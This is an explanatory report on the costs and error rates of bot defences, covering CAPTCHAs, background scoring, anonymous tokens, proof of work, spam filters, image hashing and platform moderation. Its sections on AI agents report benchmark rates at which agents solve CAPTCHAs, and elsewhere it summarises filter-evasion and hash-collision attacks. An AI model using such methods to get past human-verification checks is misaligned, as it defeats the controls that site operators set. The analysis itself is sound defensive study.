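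The true number of hours could well be higher, because more than 13 million websites used reCAPTCHA by 2023 and most people are slower than computing students. Google refused the researchers access to its data, so they couldn't update the 2010 figure.

Their estimate that Google's tracking cookies were worth $888 billion is much weaker. A cookie is a small file that lets a website recognise a returning browser. The researchers multiplied 329 billion sessions by $2.70, the average lifetime value of a cookie, as if every session created a new one. If 100 million people had each received one new cookie a year for nine years, the total would be $2.4 billion. The $888 billion estimate also averages about $99 billion a year, while spending on this kind of audience data in the United States was $22 billion in 2021. The researchers also estimated that the picture and text labels were worth between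 $8.75 billion and $32.3 billion, assuming that Google could sell 250 billion of them at full price. They say that an economist would find their analysis amateurish.

Google responded to an earlier version of the study, *Dazed & Confused* (2023), in a statement published with The Register's article *Forget security*. A spokesperson said that Google used reCAPTCHA data only to improve the service and that most customers had moved to reCAPTCHA v3, which scores visitors in the background. If that is right, Google didn't earn the amounts estimated for cookies and labels, but people still spent the time solving CAPTCHAs.

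### What AI agents can solve

In 2025, AI agents (language models that can operate a browser) were still much worse than people at solving CAPTCHAs. In *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, 2025), people solved 93.3% of puzzles across 20 modern types, while the best agent solved 40.0%. *Reasoning Under Vision* (Song, Chang and colleagues, October 2025) found that most commercial models could not solve CAPTCHAs effectively. *COGNITION* (2025) reports an average first-try success rate of 42.3%, but six types stayed below 20%, including matching rotations, clicking items in order and counting dice.

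AI agents' success also varied within reCAPTCHA v2. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed in 60% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 56% and GPT-5 in 28%, usually after several attempts. On single puzzles, the three models solved 23% to 56% of fixed grids, but 2% to 21% of grids that replaced each picture after a click. When one object covered several squares, they solved at most 2%. Roundtable develops a system for proving that users are human, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

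By mid-2026 the best model had done much better on simulated puzzles. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of CAPTCHA. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 90.0%, GPT-5.4 70.0% and the weakest model 9.4%. It also tested eight of the types with an extra check on whether the clicks and movements fitted the way a puzzle is meant to be solved. The table gives the highest success rate any model reached.

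| Type | Answer checked | Answer and process checked |
|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 100% | not tested |
| Logic and arithmetic | 96.3% | not tested |
| Slider | 98.3% | 48.3% |
| Jigsaw piece | 97.8% | 29.8% |
| Missing patch | 98.3% | 50.3% |
| Pictures of one category | 98.0% | 51.5% |
| Pictures in order | 96.5% | 50.5% |
| Icons in order | 55.5% | 20.3% |
| Restoring tiles | 96.5% | 50.3% |
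| Rearranging a board | 88.0% | 90.3% |

The extra check on the process blocked most attempts by these agents. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 88.0% to 23.8% on the same eight types, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best average, 45.0%. The main results include no success rates for people, so the check's false positive rate is unknown. Someone with a tremor or an unusual input device might move in ways that the check rejects.

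Results on the live service are worse for defenders. Sivakorn and Gottlieb (2026) report in *Robot Visions* that an automated solver passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions. In the Irvine study, people eventually passed 99% of the sessions in which they saw pictures. People still did better than the solver, but by a much smaller margin than in the 2025 tests.

### A small charge on attackers

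Attackers can also get past CAPTCHAs without a program by paying CAPTCHA farms, which hire people to solve the puzzles. Motoyama and colleagues found in 2010 that these farms charged around $1 per thousand solved puzzles. At that price, solving the CAPTCHAs for 10,000 fake accounts costs $10. Paying a tenth of a cent per puzzle can deter a spammer who earns less than that from each comment, but not someone who resells concert tickets at a profit of $50.

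Comparing costs suggests that a CAPTCHA can cost each legitimate user more than it costs each attacker. With time valued at $7.50 an hour, the average reCAPTCHA session in the Irvine study cost a person 0.7 cents, and a session with pictures cost 2.1 cents. The attacker's price dates from 2010 and mostly reflects text puzzles, so solving pictures may cost attackers more.

CAPTCHA providers also describe their product as a way to raise costs. hCaptcha (2026) argues that puzzles make attacks slower and more expensive and so reduce their number, and says that most people checked through its paid services never see one. This is a seller's claim, but a program that often fails does make each pass more expensive:

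cost per pass = cost per attempt / success rate

A program that spends one cent per attempt and succeeds 20% of the time pays an average of five cents for each CAPTCHA it passes. Beyond raising this cost, a low success rate gives little protection if a site allows several attempts. *COGNITION* calculates that a program with a 60% chance of passing on each try gets through within three tries more than 90% of the time.

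The most expensive AI agent tested in *Open CaptchaWorld* in 2025 cost $94.60 to run and solved only 5% of the puzzles. Sivakorn and Gottlieb used free models on their own computers, so an attacker with suitable hardware would pay for little more than electricity.

### People whom puzzles exclude

The 2003 definition of a CAPTCHA requires only that a share α of people can pass. Von Ahn and colleagues noted that colour-blind people, for example, might fail a test that depends on telling colours apart. More puzzles of the same kind don't help them, because they are likely to fail those too.

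Many sites offer blind users a recording of spoken letters or words. In a 2010 study by Bursztein and colleagues, which Searles and colleagues summarise, people took an average of 28.4 seconds to solve audio puzzles and 9.8 seconds to solve text puzzles. They agreed on 31% of the audio answers and 71% of the text answers. A program from 2017 solved reCAPTCHA's audio puzzles with 85% accuracy in 5.4 seconds. The people and the program were tested on different recordings, so the results are only roughly comparable, but audio seems to have been hard for people and easy for software.

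An attacker can choose the audio version of a CAPTCHA as freely as a blind person can, so the test is only as secure as the version that programs solve most easily. If the site makes the recordings noisier, they become harder to understand for the people who depend on them. Someone who is both deaf and blind may be unable to use either the visual or the audio version.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, argues in its note *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* that common puzzles fail to recognise many disabled people as human, and reviews alternatives. The W3C's accessibility guidelines tell sites that use CAPTCHAs to provide versions for more than one sense. People with dyslexia, memory loss or other cognitive impairments may still find all of these versions hard.

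The 2023 edition of the guidelines therefore says that a site shouldn't make people solve a puzzle or copy out characters to log in unless it offers another way to log in or help with the task. The middle of the three compliance levels makes an exception for recognising objects, so a login page can still use picture grids at that level, but the strictest level removes the exception.

### When a harder puzzle stops helping

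Making a puzzle harder improves a CAPTCHA only if it lowers programs' pass rate more than people's. At the 2025 rates from *Open CaptchaWorld*, a site that required at least four correct answers out of five would admit 96% of people and 9% of agents, assuming independent attempts. If people solved 90% of puzzles and programs solved 80%, a site would need about 130 puzzles to wrongly reject only 5% of people and wrongly admit only 5% of programs. At ten seconds per puzzle, that would take more than 20 minutes. Once programs solve puzzles more often than people do, requiring more correct answers shuts out a larger share of people than of programs.

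A weak puzzle can also fail the cost rule. In the earlier example, where a miss cost 10,000 units and a puzzle a fiftieth of a unit, a puzzle that stopped every attacker was worth showing to everyone. If the puzzle stops only a share s of attackers, the cut-off becomes approximately

p ≥ cost of the puzzle / (s × cost of a miss)

At the example's base rate of 0.001%, showing the puzzle to everyone is worthwhile only if it stops at least 20% of attackers. Against a program that passes 92.6% of sessions, the puzzle stops only 7.4%, which raises the cut-off to about 0.0027%. The operator should then show the puzzle only to visitors who already look at least three times as suspicious as average, and needs another signal to identify them.

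## Background scoring, device tokens and proof of work in place of puzzles

When programs solve puzzles almost as often as people do, a site needs other evidence about its visitors. It can score their browsers in the background, accept an anonymous token from a company that has checked their devices, or make their computers do a calculation. Most visitors notice little or nothing, but some can't get past these checks.

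### Scoring visitors in the background

reCAPTCHA v3 never shows a puzzle. A site adds Google's script to its pages and names the actions it wants to protect, such as logging in or paying. When a visitor takes one of these actions, the browser gets a short-lived code and passes it to the site. The site's server sends the code to Google and gets back a score. As Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* guide explains, 1.0 means that the visitor is very likely legitimate and 0.0 that it is very likely a bot, so a site acts on scores below its threshold.

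The site owner chooses the threshold and how to respond to low scores. Google suggests starting at 0.5 and recommends milder measures than blocking. For example, a low score can trigger an email check at login or send a social network comment to a moderator. Google doesn't define the scores as probabilities, so the owner can't calculate the threshold from the cost rule and has to try several thresholds and compare the results.

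Google also advises owners to run the system at first without acting on its scores. This shadow deployment shows how many visitors each threshold would flag, but the owner needs a second check to estimate how many of them are people. If 1,000 visitors score below the threshold and 800 of them complete an email check, most of the flags were probably mistakes, although some bots can read email and some people will have given up on the check.

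Small sites have little choice of threshold. According to Google Cloud's *Interpret assessments for websites*, owners who haven't added a billing account receive only four of the 11 score levels: 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. A threshold of 0.4 therefore flags the same visitors as one of 0.6, and owners have only three distinct settings between flagging nobody and flagging everybody.

Turnstile, a service from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, runs small tests in the browser, such as short calculations, checks of which functions the browser supports, and searches for browser quirks and signs of human behaviour. In the recommended mode, Turnstile shows a checkbox to visitors who seem risky. A site can also make the process invisible, but then a person whom Turnstile misclassifies as a bot has nothing to click to correct the mistake.

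### Privacy and shared addresses

Background scoring works better with more data, so Google recommends running reCAPTCHA on ordinary pages as well as on forms. Tatoris and Guerreiro write in *Private Access Tokens* that the most common CAPTCHA provider sees which site a person visits, their IP address, their device and how they use the page, and connects all this with their visits to other sites. They were writing for Cloudflare, which competes with that provider.

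Cloudflare's *Turnstile Privacy Addendum* (2025) lists the visitor's IP address, the browser's stated name and version, and the TLS fingerprint, the pattern of options a program offers when it sets up an encrypted connection. Cloudflare says it can't directly identify anyone from these signals. It processes them for the site owner when it blocks bots, but decides for itself how to use them to improve its detection. InfoQ (2026) reports that Google has made site owners responsible for deciding how reCAPTCHA uses their visitors' data. This shifts legal responsibility but doesn't in itself reduce how much data Google receives.

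These systems have less information about people who protect their privacy. *Private Access Tokens, also not great*, a post on the security blog Educated Guesswork, explains that many sites judge visitors by the past behaviour of their IP address or by a cookie from an earlier visit. Private browsing hides old cookies from the site, and services such as Tor replace the visitor's address with one that many people share. Some sites respond by showing a CAPTCHA to everyone they don't recognise.

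Suppose 1,000 people share one address through a virtual private network (VPN), and ten of them run bots. If a miss is 100 times as bad for the site as a false alarm, the cost rule puts the cut-off at just under 1%. Bots make up 1% of the address's users, so the site should block it unless it has other evidence. This decision is right for the site, but 99% of the people it blocks are innocent, and they will be blocked again on every other site that uses the same cut-off.

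### Anonymous tokens

A site could avoid checking people repeatedly by giving them a cookie that records an earlier success, but the cookie would also let it track them. Privacy Pass replaces the cookie with a single-use token that doesn't identify its holder. Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024), in *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, describe a system with four parties: the visitor's browser, the site, an attester that checks the visitor or device, and an issuer that signs tokens. In simplified form, the process works like this:

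1. The site asks the browser for a token from an issuer that the site trusts.
2. The attester checks, for example, that the visitor has solved a CAPTCHA, has a valid account or is using an approved device.
3. The browser picks a random number, disguises it and sends it to the issuer.
4. The issuer signs the disguised number and returns it.
5. The browser removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and its signature form the token.
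6. The browser sends the token to the site, which checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the token before.

One way to do this uses RSA, a common signature method. The issuer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d gives back the original number, if each result is replaced by its remainder after division by n. To get a signature on the number m, the browser chooses a random r and sends m × r^e. The issuer raises this to the power d:

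(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r (mod n)

The browser divides by r to get m^d, the signature on m. The issuer never sees m or m^d. For any token and any request in the issuer's records, some value of r would connect the two, so every request fits every token equally well. The site and the issuer can't match tokens to requests from these numbers, even if they share their records.

The issuer and the site may still be able to match a token to the browser that requested it. If only one browser requested a token in the second before a site received one, the timing identifies that browser. Browsers can avoid this by collecting tokens in advance. A dishonest issuer could also use a special key for one person or hide information in the tokens. Ten hidden bits would be enough to divide users into 1,024 groups. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that browsers check that everyone gets the same keys.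 If one company runs the site, the attester and the issuer, it also has to avoid checks that identify the visitor, such as an account login.

Apple adopted the system in 2022 under the name Private Access Tokens. When someone opens a site that uses Cloudflare on an iPhone, Cloudflare asks for a token. Apple checks the phone without learning which site the person is visiting, and Cloudflare then issues the token and skips the CAPTCHA without learning about the device. At launch, Tatoris and Guerreiro of Cloudflare, which issues the tokens, forecast that this would remove nearly all the CAPTCHAs the company showed to people with supported devices.

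### What depends on the device maker

According to Educated Guesswork, Apple's checks for a Private Access Token confirm that the hardware is genuine and that its owner has an iCloud account in good standing, and Apple can limit how many tokens each device gets. The token doesn't show that a person is present. hCaptcha, which sells a rival product, points out that attackers already know how to automate phones.

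Attackers can also collect tokens on many devices and use them from one computer. For example, a hundred second-hand phones at $100 each, with a limit of 100 tokens per phone per day, would produce 3.65 million tokens in a year at about 0.3 cents each. That is about three times what CAPTCHA farms charged for a solved puzzle in 2010. A limit of ten tokens a day would raise the price to 2.7 cents, but people who visit many sites would run out and have to solve puzzles again.

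As more people get tokens, things can get worse for those without them. Suppose one visit in 1,000 comes from a bot and no bot has a token. If 30% of people have tokens, about 0.14% of the visits without one come from bots. If 99% of people have them, the share rises to 9%. Someone with an unsupported phone then looks 64 times as suspicious, despite behaving the same way. A site that blocks all visitors without tokens would also lose far fewer customers than before. Educated Guesswork expects sites to become stricter for this reason, and says that good privacy protection makes it easier for them to require tokens.

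Davidson and colleagues suggest that issuers accept several kinds of check, including CAPTCHAs, so that people don't need a particular device. As with audio CAPTCHAs, the token is then only as hard to get as the easiest check. Sites also can't see which attester approved a token, so if attackers break one attester's check, a site can no longer trust any token from issuers that rely on that attester, even if another attester properly checked the person.

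The device maker can also cause problems by accident. In *Problem with Private Access Token (PAT)*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an app developer reports that the token process stopped working for all the app's users one October and later started again. The developer had to ask Apple what had gone wrong.

Google's new challenge for suspicious visitors, which is still in preview, also depends on approved software. The site shows a QR code for the visitor to scan with a phone. Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) reports that Android phones need a recent version of Google Play Services, so phones whose owners have removed Google's software will fail. For now, though, Google still offers picture and audio challenges to people who can't complete the phone check.

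### Making computers pay

Proof of work needs no information about the visitor. The site sends a random text, and the browser has to find a number that, when hashed together with the text, gives a result starting with k zero bits. A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that nobody can predict without running the function, so the browser can only try one number after another. This takes 2^k attempts on average, while the site can check the answer with one.

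Suppose a puzzle takes 2 seconds on a cheap phone and 0.1 seconds on one core of a server. An attacker would need about 28 core-hours to solve a million puzzles, which costs about $1.40 at 5 cents per core-hour. Over a million visits, people with cheap phones would wait a total of 556 hours, worth about $4,200 at the $7.50 an hour used for CAPTCHAs. The table shows the effect of making the puzzle harder.

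| Time on a cheap phone | Time on a server | Attacker's cost per million | People's waiting time per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.1 seconds | $1.40 | 556 hours |
| 20 seconds | 1 second | $14 | 5,600 hours |
| 24 minutes | 72 seconds | $1,000 | 400,000 hours |

The last row matches the price of a million CAPTCHAs at $1 per thousand. To charge attackers that much, the site would have to make some visitors wait 24 minutes.

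Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton raised this kind of objection in 2004, when some engineers hoped to stop spam by requiring a puzzle for every email. They calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, given that spammers can use hijacked computers. Data from a large internet provider showed that a puzzle that hard would also have prevented many legitimate senders from sending as much mail as usual.

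A scraper, a program that copies web pages in bulk, may be easier to deter than a spammer because it can earn very little from each page. If a million pages are worth $1 to its operator, paying $1.40 to get them loses money, though a company that expects to earn $100 from them would still pay. The puzzles also slow the scraper down, because a processor core that takes 0.1 seconds to solve each one can open at most ten pages a second. Both effects disappear if the scraper can solve one puzzle and then download thousands of pages.

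### Anubis and the AI scrapers

Site owners have long used robots.txt files to ask bots to stay away from certain pages, but compliance is voluntary. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) found that scrapers follow some requests and ignore others. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) cites several studies that found a rapid rise in robots.txt requests aimed at AI companies and in other attempts to block their scrapers.

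Many site owners have turned to Anubis, a program that requires each new browser to solve a proof-of-work puzzle before it can reach a website. A browser that has solved the puzzle can open further pages without solving another. In *Block AI scrapers with Anubis*, Anubis's developer, Xe Iaso, explains that the most common scrapers fail because they can't run JavaScript, the language the puzzle is written in, and that most of the others lack modern features it needs. By this account, Anubis at first stopped scrapers mainly by testing whether they had a modern browser, and the amount of computation mattered less.

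Scraper operators can pass Anubis's proof-of-work test by using better software. According to the encyclopedia article *Anubis (software)*, the security researcher Tavis Ormandy showed that it is easy to write a program that solves the puzzles faster than a visitor's browser can, and he considered the cost negligible for a large AI company. In August 2025 Codeberg, a site that hosts software projects, reported that AI scrapers had learned to solve the puzzles. Anubis still blocks scrapers that can't run JavaScript, so it may continue to reduce the load on a site even though more capable scrapers get through. The evidence for its effect comes mainly from its developer and site operators, not from controlled measurements.

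People with old phones wait longest and use more of their battery. Anubis also blocks anyone with JavaScript turned off, which is one reason LWN, a news site about Linux, decided against it. It can keep out useful bots too. The Anubis project page calls the program a fairly drastic response and warns that sites using it will probably disappear from some search engines.

### Agents that browse for someone

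A CAPTCHA that blocks an AI agent from booking a train ticket has worked as designed, because the agent is a program. But the agent's user is a legitimate customer, for whom the block is a false positive. Sites that want such customers need a way to decide whether to accept a particular program, which a test for humans doesn't provide. heise online's *Instead of picture puzzles* reports that Google added AI agent detection when it expanded reCAPTCHA into a broader service called Cloud Fraud Defense in 2026.

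Sites have usually recognised good bots by their stated name or internet address. But anyone can copy a name, and many unrelated customers of a cloud company may share a range of addresses. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, propose a digital signature instead. Their proposal is part of an effort known as Web Bot Auth. In September 2026 it was a working-group draft at the IETF, which develops internet standards.

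The company that runs an agent publishes a public key at a web address and keeps the matching private key secret. The agent signs each request with the private key and includes the address. The signature covers at least the site's name and the signature's creation and expiry times, which should preferably be no more than 24 hours apart. The site downloads the public key, checks the signature and keeps the key for later requests. It can then allow, limit or block all requests signed under that address.

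A valid signature proves only that a holder of a key published at that address signed the parts of the request it covers. Meunier and Major stress that it doesn't show who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. A site still needs another form of permission, such as a login, to confirm that a customer approved a purchase. If the signature covers only the site's name, anyone who intercepts a request can reuse the signature for any page on that site until it expires. The agent can prevent much of this by signing the exact page and action as well.

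The signing scheme is meant for agents whose operators want sites to recognise them. Dishonest operators can leave their requests unsigned or move to a new web address whenever a site blocks the old one. The scheme could also recreate the problem of shared addresses. If ten of a provider's 1,000 users misuse its agent, a site that blocks the provider's signature also blocks the other 990. Separate signatures for each user would solve this but would let sites track people, which Privacy Pass prevents.

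A simple script can also sign its requests and pose as an agent. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) therefore proposes a reverse CAPTCHA that checks whether a language model is taking part. The site's software fills a story template with random names and values, then presents a question whose answer it has already calculated. Eight language models answered 96.5% of such questions correctly, using an average of 1,647 text tokens, the small pieces of text by which AI companies charge.

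If a million of these tokens cost 50 cents, each answer would cost about 0.08 cents, a little less than a CAPTCHA farm charged in 2010. That could deter the cheapest bulk abuse, but honest agents would also have to pay it and would fail about one question in 28. A spammer who can afford a language model would pass. Xu and Li also used classifiers to tell people, bots and agents apart by their behaviour, and these were right 95.8% of the time on average. They tested only 12 people, six bot set-ups and three agent set-ups on shopping tasks, so an unfamiliar agent could easily behave unlike any of the three.

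## Spam filters, image matching and platform moderation

A sender who passes every identity and device check can still send spam or post something illegal, so email providers and social platforms also examine the content. Spam filters weigh a message's words and its sender's record. Image matchers compare pictures with known illegal ones, and platforms train classifiers to judge new posts.

### How added words get spam through

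A word-based filter learns from messages that people have already labelled. The naive Bayes filter described earlier gives each word the weight

weight = log( share of spam containing the word / share of legitimate mail containing the word )

If a word appears in 1% of spam and 0.1% of legitimate mail, its weight is log 10, or about 2.3. A word with the opposite pattern has a weight of −2.3 and cancels the first, so padding spam with innocuous words can get it past a filter.

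Spammers have difficulty knowing which words to add to get a message past a filter. Graham-Cumming (2006), in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, describes two attacks he presented in 2004 against POPFile, a filter that each user trains on their own mail. In the first, he added random words to a short spam message, and only 0.04% of the altered messages got through. In the second, he sent 10,000 altered messages to one user, each with a hidden image that showed him whether it had arrived, and trained another filter on the results. This produced a small set of words that could get spam past that user's filter. The second attack fails if the mail program doesn't load remote images.

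A large email provider may use one filter for all its customers, which makes a list of good words more useful to a spammer. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek looked for word lists that a spammer could reuse, whereas in their query-cost model the aim was to find the smallest change that would disguise one message. They tested two filters trained on Hotmail messages. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which sets all its word weights together to fit the training labels. The table shows how many good words it took to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

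| How the spammer chooses words | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Words much more common in ordinary English than in spam | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| The first helpful words found by testing | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| The most helpful words found by testing | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

Lowd and Meek found that adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already using those words. Before words were added, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but it gave some words very large weights, which a spammer who could test messages could exploit. Training it to use smaller weights made the spammer add 60% to 100% more words. The filter was still easier to fool than naive Bayes, and they expected that shrinking the weights further would make it less accurate on ordinary mail.

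Lowd and Meek briefly tried a false positive rate of 5% instead of 10% and found that the filters became easier to evade. Flagging fewer legitimate messages requires a higher threshold, so a spammer needs to add fewer words to get a typical spam message below it.

In one test of spam filters, adding words from the most effective lists to spam messages cut the amount of spam blocked by 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for maximum entropy. Frequent retraining was the only effective defence found. After retraining on messages altered in the same way, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack. The test assumed that the operator can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

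Retraining also gives attackers a way to cause false positives. If they fill spam with ordinary words, the filter learns to treat those words as suspicious in legitimate mail. Graham-Cumming cites an experiment in which this reduced a filter's precision from 84% to 67%, and another in which it fell from 94% to 84%. In 2008 Nelson and colleagues found that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make a filter unusable. An attacker who knew enough about a particular email could keep it out of the victim's inbox 90% of the time.

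### Sender reputation and the spam folder

Spammers can add words to a message with almost no effort, but they need time to build a good sending record. Email providers therefore track how much spam has come from each internet address and domain. Graham-Cumming reports that critics questioned one successful word attack because its test messages contained few headers, the lines that record a message's sender and route. Most filters rely heavily on headers.

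Reputation helps less if the filter adds it to the word weights. An address that appears 99 times as often in spam as in legitimate mail has a weight of 4.6, and two words with weights of −2.3 each would cancel it. The operator can limit how much the words can subtract, or refuse mail from the worst addresses without checking its content. Either measure causes more false positives for legitimate senders who share a mail server with spammers. A new business has no sending record, so its first messages may look riskier than they are.

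What the filter does with suspected spam matters as much as how it scores it. Suppose losing a legitimate message costs the recipient 100 times as much as seeing a spam message. Under the cost rule, a filter that deletes mail should do so only when it is at least 99% sure. If it moves mail to a spam folder instead, and the recipient finds 90% of the misplaced messages after a delay that costs two units, the average cost of a false positive is

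0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 100 = 11.8 units

The cut-off then falls to 92%, so the filter can catch more spam. This advantage depends on people checking the folder. If they find only half of the misplaced messages, the penalty rises to 51 units and the cut-off to 98%, almost as high as for deletion. Checking also takes time, which this calculation leaves out. SpamBayes, another word-based filter, labels doubtful messages "unsure", so users can check those without reading through the obvious spam.

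Graham-Cumming recommends giving spammers no feedback, including delivery failure messages. A filter can avoid sending these messages by silently deleting spam or by moving it to a spam folder, but only the folder lets the recipient correct the filter's mistakes.

### Matching known images

Perceptual hashing is meant to give similar results for pictures that look alike, whereas the hash functions used for proof of work give an unrelated result if one pixel changes. One simple method shrinks a picture to an 8-by-8 grid of grey squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for the rest. Resizing the picture usually changes few of these 64 bits. The software reports a match if two pictures' hashes differ by no more than a set number of bits.

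A higher limit on differing bits catches more edited copies but also matches more unrelated pictures. If hashes were random, an unrelated picture would have about a 1 in 18 trillion chance of exactly matching one of a million stored hashes. Allowing up to five bits to differ raises this to 1 in 2.2 million, and allowing up to ten raises it to 1 in 100. Real hashes aren't random because many pictures share a layout, such as a bright sky above dark ground, so false matches would be more common than this.

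In August 2021 Apple announced a plan, later abandoned, to check photos uploaded to iCloud Photos against hashes of known child sexual abuse images. Under the design in Apple's (2021) security review, the phone calculates each photo's hash with a method called NeuralHash and uploads an encrypted result with the photo. Apple can't read any results, or even count the matches, until an account has about 30 matches. Reviewers then see low-resolution copies of the matching photos. If they confirm the match, Apple disables the account and reports it to a child safety organisation.

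Apple found three false matches in 100 million ordinary photos. To be cautious, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times as high, and aimed for less than a 1 in a trillion chance of wrongly flagging any account. If an account has n photos and each has a probability q of a false match, the chance of at least t false matches is

P = sum from k = t to n of C(n, k) × q^k × (1 − q)^(n − k)

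where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k photos from n. The table uses Apple's assumed rate.

| Matches required | Account with 100,000 photos | Account with 1 million photos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 63% |
| 2 | 0.47% | 26% |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million | 0.37% |
| 10 | far below 1 in a trillion | 1 in 9 million |
| 15 | far below 1 in a trillion | 1 in 3.3 trillion |
| 30 | far below 1 in a trillion | far below 1 in a trillion |

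A threshold of 15 would meet the target even for a library of a million photos. Apple chose 30 by assuming that every library was larger than the largest real one. By the same formula, a threshold of 30 meets the target for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos.

The threshold also lets some offenders go undetected. Someone with 29 known images would never be flagged. If each known image had an independent 90% chance of still matching after ordinary resizing and cropping, an account with 40 of them would have a 99.9% chance of reaching the threshold. If the owner altered the images so that each had only a 50% chance of matching, the account's chance would fall to 0.1%.

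### When false matches come together

The binomial formula assumes that every photo has the same chance of a false match and that false matches are independent. But people often take many nearly identical photos, which would tend to match or not match together. In an extreme case, a library of 100,000 photos might consist of 3,333 bursts of 30, each with a one in a million chance that all its photos match falsely. The chance of reaching the threshold would then be about 1 in 300.

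The test photos may also have differed from those in some people's libraries. Open Privacy objects that Apple revealed almost nothing about the test photos and that NeuralHash may not treat all kinds of images alike. Apple found no false matches in about 500,000 pornographic images of adults, but at the usual 95% confidence level, a sample of that size can't rule out a rate of six in a million, which is six times the rate Apple assumed. If false matches were independent, a threshold of 30 would still easily compensate for the higher rate, so photos that match falsely in groups are the greater concern.

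Attackers can create such groups on purpose. Soon after Apple's announcement, researchers extracted NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced collisions, which are different-looking pictures with the same hash. Someone who can make one false match can make 30 and try to get a victim to save them, so the binomial calculation does not apply to this attack. According to Educated Guesswork, Apple planned to run a second, independent hash on its servers to reject such pictures before anyone reviewed them. To get an innocent person reported, an attacker would have to fool both hashes and then a human reviewer. Even if Apple took no action against the account, the reviewer would have seen some of that person's pictures, which could violate their privacy.

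### Error rates on social platforms

Perceptual hashing can find only copies of known pictures, so platforms use classifiers trained on earlier moderation decisions to judge new posts, and often no human reviews the result. Social Media Today (2026) reports that TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automatically.

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to report the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. The second half of 2025 was the first period for which they had to use a common format. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the results. If accuracy, precision and recall all describe the same set of posts, they also reveal what share of those posts broke the rules. With b for that share, r for recall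 and p for precision,

1 − accuracy = b × [ (1 − r) + r × (1 − p) / p ]

The last column of the table gives b, calculated from the platforms' figures.

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of posts breaking the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| YouTube, excluding ads | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | 1.1% |
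| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible (over 100%) |

By YouTube's figures, its classifier caught almost none of the violations, and flagging nothing would have been just as accurate. TikTok's high precision seems to come from a set in which nearly every post broke the rules, and its false positive rate on that set works out at roughly 60%. Snapchat's figures can't all come from the same set. Some platforms may have averaged results across countries or languages, which would make the implied shares of rule-breaking posts unreliable. Whether or not they did, the precision figures don't allow a fair comparison between platforms.

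The counts of moderation actions are also inconsistent. YouTube reported taking about 30 million actions on its own initiative under its terms, excluding ads, but Trujillo and colleagues found only 170,000 matching entries in the EU database to which platforms must submit their decisions.

### How often platforms reverse decisions

People in the EU can ask a platform to reconsider a moderation decision. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard's tally of the official data, counts 45.3 million complaints with a reported outcome in the second half of 2025. Platforms fully or partly reversed 39.1% of these decisions. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and Snapchat 11.8%. Over a longer period, starting when the rules took effect, the European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of 165 million appealed decisions.

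A user who loses an appeal can go to an independent dispute body. Only 7,770 such cases reached a decision in the second half of 2025, and platforms lost 85.5% of them. For the first half, the Commission reported that platforms lost 52% of closed cases. People who pursue a case this far probably have stronger claims than most, so neither percentage can be generalized to all moderation decisions.

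YouTube may have a lower reversal rate than TikTok because it makes fewer errors, receives more hopeless complaints or is less willing to admit mistakes, so the gap doesn't show that TikTok makes almost five times as many errors. YouTube also suspended users 1.5 million times for clearly unfounded complaints, which may discourage others from appealing. The law firm Slaughter and May reports a preliminary Commission finding that Meta's system for challenging decisions falls short of the DSA's requirements. If users find it hard to appeal, a platform can receive few complaints despite making many errors.

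Appeals Centre Europe also accepts disputes over harmful posts that a platform left up (*Transparency Report*, 2026). It received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026, and Davies (2026) reports that it concluded that platforms systematically fail to enforce their own hate speech rules. A platform can therefore remove too many legitimate posts and still miss many harmful ones.

### YouTube's shift to automation in 2020

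When the COVID-19 pandemic sent many of its reviewers home, YouTube had to choose between removing fewer videos and letting software remove more of them without human review. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that the company chose more automation, knowing this would remove some legitimate videos. YouTube accepted lower accuracy for violent extremism and child safety, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

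| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 41,000 | 161,000 |
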